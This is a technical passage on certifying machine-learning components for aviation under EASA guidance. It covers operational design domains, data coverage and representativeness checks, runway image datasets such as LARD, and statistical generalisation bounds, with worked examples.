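0 ≤ Mach ≤ 0.4 and −1,300 ft ≤ altitude ≤ 15,000 ft

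In the example, the engineers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model itself to 0 ft and above. The rest of the constituent must prevent the model from being used for take-offs below 0 ft. The table classifies data points relative to the model's ODD.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data in the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
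| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination the function must handle | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits, in a combination outside the intended function | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where no runway exists |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
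| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft, wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but outside it if a missing parameter had been listed | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

The published definition of a corner case requires only one parameter at its limit, so every edge case would also be a corner case. The paper's examples all have two parameters at their limits, so the table uses two as well. "Edge case" also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary engineering use, where it can mean any rare or awkward condition.

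A point's category depends on whether it is compared with the model's ODD or the constituent's. For example, Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the constituent. The constituent must therefore handle such a point without passing it to the model, for instance by filtering it out or switching to a conventional function.

An outlier can also mean that the ODD is too small. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude them, or they missed a requirement and will discover it in service, in which case the true limit is closer to Mach 0.5. Kaakai and colleagues therefore want engineers to analyse outliers and update the ODD where necessary. A simple range check will find the cargo aircraft, because a speed of Mach 0.45 exceeds a written limit.

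Inliers are harder to detect because a wrongly scaled altitude of 2,000 ft looks like any other altitude of 2,000 ft. Comparing the value with an independent source, such as a second type of sensor, may expose the error.

The novelty contains no error. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same true airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. A model that receives only Mach number and altitude cannot distinguish a slow take-off in cold air from a faster one in warm air. In the example, a point at Mach 0.3 gets the response that suits Mach 0.225. This effect is unrealistically large, because a fall from 0.3 to 0.225 at constant airspeed would require the absolute temperature to rise by 78%. Warming the air from −13 °C to 17 °C would lower Mach 0.3 only to about 0.284. But the mechanism is real, and a smaller unexplained shift is harder to notice.

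### Building an ODD from the top down

EASA requires an ODD but prescribes no format or procedure for writing one. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (Werner, 2025) proposed a table language adapted from ISO 34503. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) developed it further in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*.

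Their framework has five steps. The developers write the concept of operations, define the OD, divide the system into functions to identify which ones use machine learning, define an ODD for each ML constituent, and use that ODD to help choose the model's inputs. Each row of the OD table names a condition, marks it as included or excluded, and gives its value and unit. The ODD table has the same columns, plus one for the distribution of the data and one for the sensor that supplies the data.

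To get from the OD to the ODD, the developers check whether each condition matters to the constituent's function, and whether it is a physical range or an influence on how the data are distributed. They then convert the conditions into the quantities the network receives, add the sensors' characteristics, and use standards, existing data sets and a model of how the objects in the scene relate to each other to find missing conditions. Experts review the result.

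The team tried this on PYCASX, a Python program modelled on the ACAS X family of airborne collision avoidance systems. PYCASX uses neural networks to compress the ACAS X lookup tables, which are too large for current avionics. One constituent, VCAS, advises the pilot to climb or descend, and another, HCAS, advises turns. The OD covers aeroplanes between 10,000 and 66,000 ft in one class of European airspace, with vertical speeds of up to 5,000 ft per minute, and it excludes adverse weather.

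VCAS does not need latitude, longitude or absolute altitude, because only the difference in height between the two aircraft matters. The range of that difference follows from the OD. If each aircraft moves towards the other at 5,000 ft per minute and the system looks 60 seconds ahead, the difference can be at most 10,000 ft. The network never receives the flight rules as an input, but they stay in the ODD because they affect how aircraft behave and therefore which encounters occur.

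The researchers checked the outcome against 11 requirements drawn from EASA's objectives and judged that it met eight fully and three partially. This is a modest test, since they chose the requirements and graded their own work on a single system. One of the partial results concerns the ODD itself, where the distribution column is empty for every parameter that varies because the team could fill it in only after collecting data. The ODD is meant to guide that collection, so a developer has to estimate the distributions first and correct them later.

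The team acknowledges that the table also cannot express conditions that link several parameters or show how conditions change over time. It can list the two ranges in the take-off example, but not the rule that excludes the corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 ft.

It is more troubling that the ODD sets both the pilot's reaction time and the GPS error to zero, as earlier research on these networks did. Taken literally, the ODD excludes every encounter with a human pilot. The framework led the team to list the reaction time, which is useful, but the ODD still doesn't describe service well if the value is unrealistic.

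### Building an ODD from recorded data

The DLR team could not tell whether EASA would accept an ODD derived from collected data as well. Christensen and colleagues, also at DLR, propose this approach for systems whose operating conditions experts cannot fully describe. They argue that experts can often state a parameter's range, but that how parameters are related can be almost impossible to define in advance when it depends on something as complex as weather.

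Their open-source program, autoSAFE, starts from records of operation, each a list of parameter values. It sets some aside for later, merges near-duplicates among the rest and surrounds each remaining record xᵢ with a bell-shaped function:

αᵢ(x) = exp( −½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ² )

This "affinity" is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. The program then combines the affinities of all N records:

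α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If two records each give a new point an affinity of 0.5, the combined value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The spacing of the records determines the width σ of each bell. With 1,000 records, a bell can be up to about 2.6 times as wide as the typical gap between neighbours, enough to cover the gaps. Isolated records get much narrower bells, so a single unusual flight adds little to the ODD.

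If the team also has records of conditions that must stay outside the domain, the program shrinks the nearby bells until the affinity at each of those records falls below a chosen limit. Finally, it uses the records it set aside to choose a threshold, the minimum affinity for a point to count as inside. To exclude at most 10% of valid records when 999 are set aside, it uses their 100th-lowest affinity. The 10% limit holds for future records only if they come from the same source as those set aside.

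Christensen and colleagues first tried this on artificial ODDs whose true shape they knew, and compared it with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains every record. They scored each method's overlap with the true region from 0 to 1. On a banana-shaped region, autoSAFE scored 0.775 and the hull 0.338, because the hull fills in the curve. Established statistical methods also did better than the hull, and on each of the five test shapes at least one of them ranked points more accurately than autoSAFE. The argument for autoSAFE is therefore that it gives the same result every time, whatever the order of the records, and requires no training, which would need assurance of its own.

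The aviation tests used VCAS and HCAS again, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively. The researchers compared each data-driven ODD with a known one on a million test points. Over 99% of the points that autoSAFE accepted were inside the known ODD. But at the 10% threshold it accepted only 59% of the points inside the known ODD for VCAS, and 46% for HCAS. The recorded states did not cover large parts of either domain.

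The known ODDs in these tests were boxes without dependencies, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the method can discover dependencies, which was the reason for using data. A separate experiment tested this more directly. The team removed a region of VCAS encounters in which the aircraft were within 300 ft of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of new points from that region, while autoSAFE accepted 4%, or 0.6% when given the removed records as examples of what to exclude.

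Christensen and colleagues state that the resulting ODD shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It will include dangerous conditions that crews often fly in and exclude safe conditions that nobody recorded.

The data-driven VCAS domain also omits the other aircraft's vertical speed. That aircraft flew level in every record, so its vertical speed was always zero. With no spread from which to calculate a width, the researchers left the parameter out. Unless someone adds a separate rule, the resulting ODD places no limit on the other aircraft's vertical speed and includes encounters with a rapidly climbing aircraft. The top-down ODD for the same function gives the parameter a range of ±5,000 ft per minute.

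The choice of ranges varies as well. The table compares three ODDs for horizontal collision avoidance, including one from the MLEAP project.

| Parameter | MLEAP | Top-down example | Reference for the data-driven test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft (ft) | 499 to 185,318 | 0 to 122,000 | 0 to 50,000 |
| Time to conflict or closest approach (s) | 0 to 101 | 0 to 60 | 0 to 80 |
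| Own speed (ft per second) | 50 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,013 | 840 to 870 |
| Other aircraft's speed (ft per second) | 0 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,013 | 760 to 870 |

The top-down ODD has 18 parameters and the MLEAP ODD has six. The MLEAP ODD does not restrict the type of aircraft, for example, so a data set that matches it could include helicopters. Some of this difference is deliberate, because Christensen and colleagues chose to study only a subset of the full conditions.

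It also lacks units, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out. That paper gives the MLEAP speeds in feet per minute, but the upper limit of 1,200 would then be about 12 knots, so the figures must be in feet per second. Confusion over units is one way inliers get into a data set.

### The parameter nobody listed

Both methods can omit a parameter that matters. Experts may not think of it, and recorded data may lack it or show no variation in it. Nothing in the specification then shows that it is missing. For example, if an ODD is defined only by Mach number and altitude, two take-offs with the same values are the same point in it, even if the air temperatures differ. A data set can therefore cover the whole ODD without including any data from hot days.

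Checks in flight don't solve this. Kaakai and colleagues observe that if engineers could detect a novelty at run time, they would already have made the relevant feature a parameter of the ODD. Checking the output can help if the model's response falls outside its permitted range. It would not help in the take-off example, because the response is normal for a different speed.

Images make the problem much worse. A camera picture may have a million pixels and an ODD perhaps a dozen parameters, so a vast number of different pictures share the same parameter values. At the same distance, visibility and brightness, one runway may have worn markings and another a road beside it. EASA accepts that some parameters, especially in computer vision, need a "semantic approach", which defines them in terms such as weather conditions or the time of year. These terms are easy to understand but do not determine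 the pixel values.

Developers also can't easily tell which visual patterns a network relies on. It might depend on a simulator's colour grading, for example, which few people would think of as an operating condition. Deriving the ODD from the pixels instead is not yet realistic. Christensen and colleagues tested their method in at most 12 dimensions. With a fixed threshold, it accepted 86% of the points outside the true region in only five dimensions, although choosing the threshold from held-out records largely corrected this.

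Under EASA's approach, specialists in the wider system and in the ML constituent review the parameters, ranges and dependencies, including those defined in words, for correctness and completeness. The team revises the ODD as it learns more during training, and may stop revising once the model or the constituent meets certain performance requirements. Proposed Issue 03 has counterparts to the objectives on defining and validating the ODD.

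Reviewers are good at finding conditions already known to cause trouble. A pilot will ask about low sun and wet runways, and a camera engineer about vibration. They are less likely to notice that the network is sensitive to something people ignore. The DLR framework adds a useful rule from road practice, which is that developers assume any unlisted condition has no effect and must then validate that assumption. Reviewers can therefore challenge an omission, but only if they think of the missing condition, such as air temperature. There is also no measure of how complete a parameter list is, so two competent panels could approve quite different ODDs for the same function, much like the three in the table.

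Refining the operational design domain by iteration works when a missing parameter causes failures that engineers can see. If a landing network performs badly on some images and an engineer notices that they all show wet runways, the team can add surface water as a parameter. But the stopping rule is only as reliable as the tests it uses. If every test flight took place in cool air, high temperatures cannot lower the score, and the team may stop without adding temperature as a parameter.

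Kaakai and colleagues expect some of these discoveries to come from experience in service. That may be acceptable when a function's failure would be minor, but it is a poor plan when the first unexpected failure could be serious. This risk supports EASA's decision to exclude the two highest assurance levels for now.

Teams could record more conditions than the ODD requires, such as air temperature, runway surface and camera age, and check whether the model's errors vary with any of them. In the take-off example, this would reveal the effect of temperature if some of the flights took place on hot days.

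## Showing that the data cover the domain

Once developers have written an ODD, they must show that their data match it. EASA's *Concept Paper* defines a data set as complete if it covers the whole ODD as thoroughly as the data requirements specify. It defines a data set as representative if its main characteristics occur in about the same proportions as they do in service.

Suppose 90% of the runways where a landing network is used are dry, 9% are wet and 1% have snow. A set of 3,000 pictures with 1,000 of each surface is complete for this parameter but far from representative. A set of 40 pictures, with 36 of dry runways and 4 of wet ones, is as representative as a set of that size can be, but it is incomplete because it has no snow. Random sampling doesn't prevent this, since 40 pictures drawn at random from service would include no snow about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰).

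Extra examples of rare conditions help training, but an error rate is meaningful only if each condition is weighted by how often it occurs in service. If the network fails on 1% of dry runways, 2% of wet ones and 30% of snowy ones, its error rate on the balanced set is 11%. In service it would be 0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 1.4%. Developers who know the service proportions can make this correction for any complete set, but not for the 40 pictures, which provide no error rate for snow.

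*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which a representative set must also cover the full range of every parameter. The 40 pictures would fail both tests under this definition.

### Dividing the domain into boxes

The most direct completeness check that EASA suggests is to divide each ODD parameter into intervals, which splits the domain into boxes, and count the samples in each box. An empty box is a gap in the data. The applicant chooses narrower intervals for parameters that need finer resolution.

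The number of boxes is the product of the number of intervals for each parameter, so it grows very quickly as parameters are added. Ten parameters with ten intervals each give 10¹⁰ boxes. One of the largest public sets of runway images has about 110,000 images, which could occupy at most 0.0011% of those boxes.

Some boxes are impossible because parameters depend on each other. If distance and visibility both run from 0 to 10 km in ten equal steps, the rule that distance must not exceed visibility excludes 45 of their 100 combinations. This removes 45% of all the boxes but leaves 5.5 billion. Removing impossible boxes is worthwhile, but a few such rules cannot offset the growth in the number of boxes as parameters are added.

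Combinatorial coverage is a weaker target that grows much more slowly. It includes the pairwise coverage in EASA's final check and its extension to triples. For ten parameters with ten intervals each:

| Target | Combinations to cover | Covered by one picture | Fewest pictures that could suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every interval of each parameter | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Every pair | 4,500 | 45 | 100 |
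| Every triple | 120,000 | 120 | 1,000 |
| Every box | 10¹⁰ | 1 | 10¹⁰ |

A real set usually needs more pictures than these minimums, but a simulator can feasibly cover every triple. Failures that require four particular conditions at once can still go unnoticed.

### A coverage check for collision avoidance

In April 2026 a team at DLR proposed a way to keep the stricter target of filling every relevant box. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, shrink the domain in five steps:

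1. Merge related parameters where this hides no safety-relevant difference, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, and whether each dependency follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
3. Turn the dependencies into rules that exclude impossible or harmless combinations.
4. Divide each parameter into intervals, with finer ones where the parameter matters more for safety.
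5. Check which of the remaining boxes contain at least one recorded state, list the empty ones, create scenarios to fill them, and repeat.

The team tried this on VerticalCAS, which gives the same kind of climb or descend advice as VCAS. It has five variables, which the team divided into 100 intervals for the height difference, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the seconds until closest approach, and 9 for the previous advisory, making 55,296,000 boxes. Treating the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advisory as single intervals reduced this to 192,000. The team did not need to merge parameters and used equal intervals throughout.

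Two rules reduced the number further. The other aircraft flies level in these scenarios and the pilot's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 ft per minute, about 53 ft per second. With τ seconds left, the two can therefore come within 100 ft vertically only if their height difference is now at most

h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 53 ft/s × τ)

Ten seconds before closest approach, this is about 630 ft. The team excluded any larger difference and any encounter in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 boxes, 60% fewer than before.

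The team's existing data, 1.97 million recorded states, occupied 6,455 of the 192,000 boxes (3.4%). The two rules left 76,416 boxes, of which only 2,001 contained any data (2.6%), so more than two thirds of the occupied boxes were ones the team considered irrelevant. The researchers expected low coverage because nobody had designed the original scenarios to fill the domain, but the result illustrates that a large data set can cover little of its domain. The practical benefit is the list of 74,415 empty boxes, which a team can fill with one scenario each. Scenarios that landed in boxes at random would take about 900,000 attempts to fill all 76,416.

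However, the claim that the reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination is doubtful. Suppose that, 10 seconds before closest approach, the pilot's aircraft is 20 ft below the other one and descending at 300 ft per minute. The rule excludes this encounter because the aircraft are moving apart vertically. But they will then pass only 70 ft apart vertically, within the team's own 100 ft threshold for a near collision. Moving apart also doesn't protect them if the network wrongly advises a climb.

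The largest cut, from 55 million boxes to 192,000, depends on ignoring two variables. One is the previous advisory, which VerticalCAS uses to keep its advice consistent. Its advice for the same geometry can therefore depend on the previous advisory, yet a box counts as covered even if the data include only one of the nine possible previous advisories. The method would be more convincing if it kept at least the pairs and triples that involve the ignored variables.

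Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that a filled box shows only that the system has run under those conditions, not that it behaved correctly. The method also works only for parameters with a numerical scale or a natural order. Time of day can be expressed as a light level, but runway marking type has neither and would need separate treatment.

### Comparing distributions

Counting boxes does not check proportions. For simple parameters, EASA suggests standard goodness-of-fit tests, which measure how far the data depart from a specified distribution. The chi-square test compares the observed number O in each category with the expected number E:

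χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

If a set of 1,000 runway pictures has 930 dry, 65 wet and 5 snowy runways, but the specification requires 900, 90 and 10, then χ² = 1 + 6.9 + 2.5 = 10.4. A random sample from the specified distribution would be at least this far off only about 0.5% of the time, so the set fails the test at the usual significance levels. For continuous quantities such as altitude, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

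These tests require knowing the distribution of conditions in service in advance, but for a new function there may be no records of it. They also usually check one parameter at a time, so a dataset can pass for both surface and time of day even if every snowy image was taken at noon.

Pictures need other tools, because nobody can list every possible background as a parameter. Principal component analysis (PCA) treats each picture as a list of pixel values and finds the directions in which the pictures differ most. Each picture can then be plotted as a point along two or three of these directions. EASA expects a complete set to fill the plot evenly, so clusters or empty areas suggest a problem. But an empty area can also mean that no such pictures exist, and two pictures that look quite different to a pilot may fall on the same point.

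Entropy measures how varied or unpredictable data are. Cluttered city surroundings have higher entropy than open fields, and EASA suggests using entropy to find regions so complex that the data probably contain too few examples of them. High entropy alone does not show that data are representative. The balanced runway set above has an entropy of 1.58 bits for surface type, while the true service mix has only 0.52 bits. Similarity measures compare individual samples across data sets, for example to check whether the test pictures resemble the training pictures.

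The first CoDANN report proposed a more general check, the distribution discriminator. This is a function D that takes a data set and returns the probability that it comes from the intended distribution. It must meet two requirements:

- D is high for data sets that come from the distribution.
- D is low for data sets that do not.

The second requirement is necessary because a function that always returned 1 would satisfy the first and be useless. Neither requirement needs labelled pictures, so checking a discriminator takes fairly little work. But developers can test the second requirement only on unsuitable data they already have, so a discriminator that reliably rejects snow may still accept an unfamiliar kind of glare.

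Because there are many methods, EASA wants applicants to set requirements for selecting and verifying a technique before they use it. Otherwise, applicants could choose whichever test the data pass.

### What MLEAP found when it tried the tools

EASA commissioned the MLEAP project partly to find out which of these methods work. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis spent two years on it and reported their results in *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024). They reviewed more than 80 references, tried the most promising methods on small or familiar data sets, and then applied the suitable ones to three aviation uses: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, and keeping drones clear of other aircraft with ACAS Xu.

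The damage pictures gave the most informative results. A commercial tool called Cleanlab found that 7.7% of the 3,659 training pictures of dents were blurry and 3.9% were near-duplicates. The rates in the validation and test sets were similar or lower, so the consortium saw no serious problem. The lightning damage dataset had only 28 training, 6 validation and 3 test pictures, and two of the training pictures were near-duplicates. Three test pictures are too few to establish the 95% accuracy the consortium was aiming for. Cleanlab also flagged three labels as probably wrong, but a manual check found that the labels were better than the network's answers in all three cases.

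The points in the PCA plot for dents were spread fairly evenly. The lightning pictures formed one tight cluster and a second spread very sparsely over a large area. The consortium could not tell from the plot whether the real range of lightning damage is narrow and the pictures are unrepresentative of it, or the range is wide and mostly missing from the data. The two cases need different remedies, so an inspector who knows what lightning damage looks like would have to decide which is true.

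The team then enlarged the set by augmentation, adding altered copies of existing pictures, and the lightning area of the plot filled up. The MLEAP Consortium took this as a sign that augmentation had worked, which seems too generous a judgement of completeness. Altered copies of 28 pictures can teach a network to tolerate changes in angle or brightness, but they contain no new lightning strikes and so don't cover any more kinds of damage.

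Similarity measures gave inconclusive results in the early experiments, so the consortium did not apply them to the aviation data. EASA's guidance still lists them. PCA and entropy did not work on the numerical representations of speech.

The consortium found it promising to combine several tools, but not to rely on any single one. It found no method that measures completeness or representativeness directly, described the information the methods provide as "fuzzy", and considered rigorous expert analysis necessary throughout. There is still no absolute test of whether a data set matches the real world. EASA likewise expects most assessments of completeness to need extensive expert judgement.

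This makes the evidence hard to audit. Two experts can disagree about the same plot, and there is no agreed threshold to settle it. As in reviews of the ODD, experts may also miss gaps they did not anticipate. The tools are most useful for giving experts specific things to explain, such as an empty area or a cluster of near-duplicates.

### Runway pictures from virtual globes and simulators

Labelled pictures from real approaches are scarce and expensive, so researchers generate most of theirs. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) presents an open dataset made with Google Earth Studio, which renders views from satellite imagery laid over a terrain model. A script chooses the camera positions along an approach. A short calculation from the runway's coordinates and the camera's position then locates each runway corner in the image, so a runway measured once can be labelled in any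 number of pictures.

In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) built a larger version from five sources. Valentin and colleagues trained their runway network on it.

| | LARD | LARDv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Google Earth Studio, plus some real footage | Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane and Flight Simulator |
| Pictures | 14,433 for training; 2,221 synthetic and 103 real for testing | About 110,000, all synthetic |
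| Airports | 16 for training, 40 for synthetic testing | 260, about half for training and half for testing |
| Sideways angle from the runway | ±4° | ±3° |
| Roll angle | ±10° | ±30° far out, narrowing to ±10° |
| Conditions | Clear daylight | Clear weather |

Both sets vary the position and attitude of the aircraft, the airport and its surroundings. LARDv2 draws each position and angle uniformly from its range, with ten random poses in each of three distance bands for every runway. Uniform sampling favours completeness over representativeness, because real approaches cluster around the ideal path. Even so, about 980 runways with 30 poses each give fewer than 30,000 distinct poses. Dividing each of the six position and attitude parameters into ten intervals would give a million combinations of intervals, and the set could cover at most 3% of them.

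About a quarter of the planned LARDv2 pictures are missing. Some camera positions were inside hillsides, and some runways had missing markings or an unrealistically wavy surface. Discarding such pictures is reasonable, but it probably removes more from mountainous airports than from flat ones, so the remaining pictures may cover the domain less completely than planned.

Automatic labels also need checking. The public runway database was often wrong by several metres, so LARDv2 corrected it with a network trained on 500 hand-labelled overhead views. A landing network is then tested against positions whose accuracy depends on another network. They may well be accurate enough, but a safety case would have to show that they are.

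Cappi and colleagues used the original LARD to show how to check data against an ODD. Google Earth Studio could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes, so they restricted the ODD to clear daylight. An applicant may narrow an ODD, but here the function was restricted because of the tool's limits.

They checked completeness by plotting aircraft positions and airports, and found that the training positions spanned the whole permitted approach cone. But *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) checked 12,212 LARD training pictures against the same cone and found only 7,868 of them, about 64%, inside it. Both results can be true, because some positions can span the cone while others lie outside it. A picture must satisfy all six ranges at once, and if pictures satisfied each range independently 93% of the time, only 65% would satisfy all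 six. Plots of one or two parameters might not reveal how many pictures fall outside the domain. An automatic check of every picture takes little computation and should come first.

To assess representativeness, Cappi and colleagues compared the training set with the test set, which they assumed accurately represented the ODD. Since nearly all of both sets came from the same tool, the comparison mostly shows that the tool was used consistently. They left for future work the question of whether synthetic images represent real ones.

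That question matters most for conditions that simulation leaves out. Virtual globes cannot produce clouds or changing weather and offer little night imagery. Flight simulators can produce these conditions, but LARDv2 uses only good weather so that its five sources remain comparable. Ducoffe and colleagues also warn that Google's undisclosed methods of blending and adjusting satellite images could introduce artificial patterns. Using several sources reduces reliance on any one, and Bougacha and colleagues found that networks trained on all five did best on average. But the images from all five still lack the effects of a dirty lens, low sun on wet tarmac or a vibrating camera.

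The 103 real pictures in LARD are the only direct check on whether its synthetic pictures are realistic, and they are too few to cover much. They come from online videos of landings at 36 airports, mostly shot from inside the cockpit, and the runway tends to be towards the bottom right of the frame. With no record of the aircraft's distance, LARD uses the time left before landing instead. Synthetic data can cover an ODD very efficiently, but a developer still needs a substantial set of real pictures to show that the synthetic ones resemble the world.

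### Frames from the same approach or airport

Even a complete and representative test set gives misleading results if it is too similar to the training set, a problem called leakage. Suppose a team films 100 approaches and assigns each frame at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. A test frame from the middle of an approach has at least one of its two neighbours in the training set 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²). A network that had merely memorised its training pictures would do well on such a test.

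Keeping whole approaches together removes the near-identical neighbours, but two approaches to one runway still share its markings, buildings and surrounding fields. LARDv2 therefore assigns whole airports to either training or testing. The original LARD also tests mainly on airports absent from its training set. It deliberately includes real footage of five runways from the training set, to measure the effect of moving from synthetic to real pictures separately from the effect of a new runway.

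Similar pictures within a test set cause a different problem, because they make it look larger than it is. If there are m pictures of each runway, and ρ is the correlation between the network's errors on two pictures of the same runway, then n pictures are worth only about

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. LARD has about 451 training pictures and 28 synthetic test pictures per runway. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, the 14,433 training pictures would be worth about 310 independent ones if a team used them for testing, while the 2,221 test pictures are worth about 600. The smaller set is the better test because it has more runways. Adding runways is nearly always more valuable than adding frames.

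Sets split by airport can still have other things in common. Both halves of LARDv2 come from the same five sources, with the same simulated camera and good weather. To check whether a network relies on the look of those sources, a team can hold out a whole source for testing, as Bougacha and colleagues did in some of their experiments, or, better, test on real flights.

The right split between training and test data also depends on the ODD. If a landing aid is approved for any runway of a given type, the test must use airports that are not in the training data. If it is approved for twenty named airports, training on those airports is legitimate, and the test should use different flights, on different days and preferably in different seasons.

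## Statistical guarantees inside the domain

A test score measures performance only on the test set, but a safety case must also cover images the network has yet to see. EASA therefore asks, in objective LM-04, for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit how much worse the network can perform in operation than it did in development. These bounds assume that operational inputs come from the same distribution as the development data, so they hold only inside the domain that the data represent.

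EASA starts from two errors. The in-sample error, E_in, is the network's error on its training data. The out-of-sample error, E_out, is the error to expect in operation. The distance between them is the generalisation gap:

G = |E_out − E_in|

For a landing network, the error could be the share of pictures in which a corner is more than two pixels off. If that share is 0.5% in training and would be 2% in service, the gap is 1.5 percentage points. Nobody can measure E_out in advance, so a bound is a statement of probability:

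P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the tolerated gap and δ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. The probability is over possible draws of the training data. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, more than 95% of the training sets a team could have drawn would give a gap below 0.01. The team has only one training set and cannot tell whether it is one of the exceptions.

### Bounds from the training data

Training error tends to underestimate the error on new pictures, because the training program chose weights that do well on the training pictures. The more networks it could choose from, the more likely it is that one of them fits by luck. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this range of choice as the largest number of inputs for which a family of models can reproduce every possible yes/no labelling. Straight lines on a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can separate some sets of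 three points in every possible way, but no set of four points.

EASA gives this bound as an example, with d for the VC dimension and n for the number of training inputs:

G < √( [ d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ) ] / n )

A VC dimension of 10⁶ is modest for a vision network with millions of weights. With that dimension and 10⁸ training pictures, 2n/d is 200 and its natural logarithm is about 5.3. The fraction is 5.3 million divided by 100 million, or 0.053, and its square root is 0.23. Under this bound, a network that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong on 23% of new pictures. Asking for more confidence hardly changes the result, because log(1/δ) adds only 3 to the 5.3 million when δ is 0.05.

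Reducing the gap to one percentage point would take about 124 billion pictures. LARDv2 has 110,000, which is fewer than the VC dimension, so the bound gives no limit. The bound is so loose because it has to hold for every possible distribution and every network in the family, including many that training would never produce. EASA concedes that bounds for large models are often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data, though it does not rule out tighter ones in future.

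### Whether newer bounds help

One way to tighten the bound is to compress the network. If a team can write the whole network down in b bits, there are at most 2^b networks to choose from, and all of them satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ:

E_out − E_in ≤ √( [ b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ] / (2n) )

A network with a million 32-bit weights has a limit of 0.33 with 10⁸ pictures. Compressing the same network to 100,000 bits would lower the limit to 0.019, but with LARDv2's 110,000 pictures it would still be 0.56. The limit applies to the compressed network, so the aircraft must fly with that version. EASA cites a more refined version of this approach from 2018.

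PAC-Bayes bounds replace the number of available networks with a measure of how far training moved the weights from a starting distribution that the team fixed before seeing the data. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks with Many More Parameters than Training Data* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) applied one to a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. The bound on its error was about 16%, while its error on test data was about 3%. Earlier bounds for such networks had exceeded 100%, so this was progress. But the result holds for a network that draws its weights at random for each prediction, which makes it awkward to certify.

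The MLEAP project tried several bounds on FashionMNIST, a public dataset of small clothing images, and then on its aviation uses. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP*, the summary of the project's final report, that the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. The bounds' behaviour also depended on the network's architecture, so conclusions about one architecture did not carry over to another. The MLEAP Consortium also reports that some measures based on the size of the weights correlated negatively with generalisation, so a team using such a measure to choose between two networks would tend to pick the one that generalises worse.

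If a network makes no mistakes on n independent pictures, no bound at 95% confidence can put its error rate below about 3/n without assuming something more about the network or the data. For example, a network with an error rate of 1/n has a clean record about 37% of the time, so a bound that put the error below 1/n would be wrong far more often than the 5% allowed. This limit applies to results from 2025 and 2026 as much as to older ones. At best, a perfect complexity bound would make training pictures as informative as test pictures.

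### Bounds from an independent test set

Once training has finished, there is only one network, and an independent test set played no part in choosing it. No bits are needed to single it out, so b is zero and the formula above becomes Hoeffding's inequality:

E_out ≤ E_test + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 independent test pictures and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.012. This limit is about 19 times tighter than the VC bound gave with 100 million training pictures, and it does not depend on the size of the network. For now, EASA points applicants to this kind of bound, but notes that it requires a large test set in addition to the training set.

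The formula can also account for testing more than one network, which Cima and colleagues allow only under careful control. For k networks, ln(1/δ) becomes ln(k/δ), so testing ten networks raises the second term only from 0.012 to 0.016. But the team must have finalized all ten before looking at any test results, because repairs based on those results would invalidate the test set.

Objective LM-14 is for the applicant to verify the anticipated bounds on the test set. This check is nearly worthless for a loose bound, because a bound of 23 points passes whenever the test error is no more than 23 points above the training error. If the LM-04 bound came from the test set, checking it against the same images adds no evidence, and the applicant would need a second independent set.

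Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful for rare failures. Getting its second term down to 10⁻⁵ would take 15 billion pictures. A network that makes no errors in the test allows a much better calculation. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

So n trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n.

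| Target | Failure-free trials needed | What that means |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign (Pai's taxiing example) | 15,000 signs | A large but feasible collection |
| 10⁻⁵ per approach | 300,000 approaches | 41 years at 20 approaches a day |
| 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | 30 million hours | 3,400 years of continuous flight |
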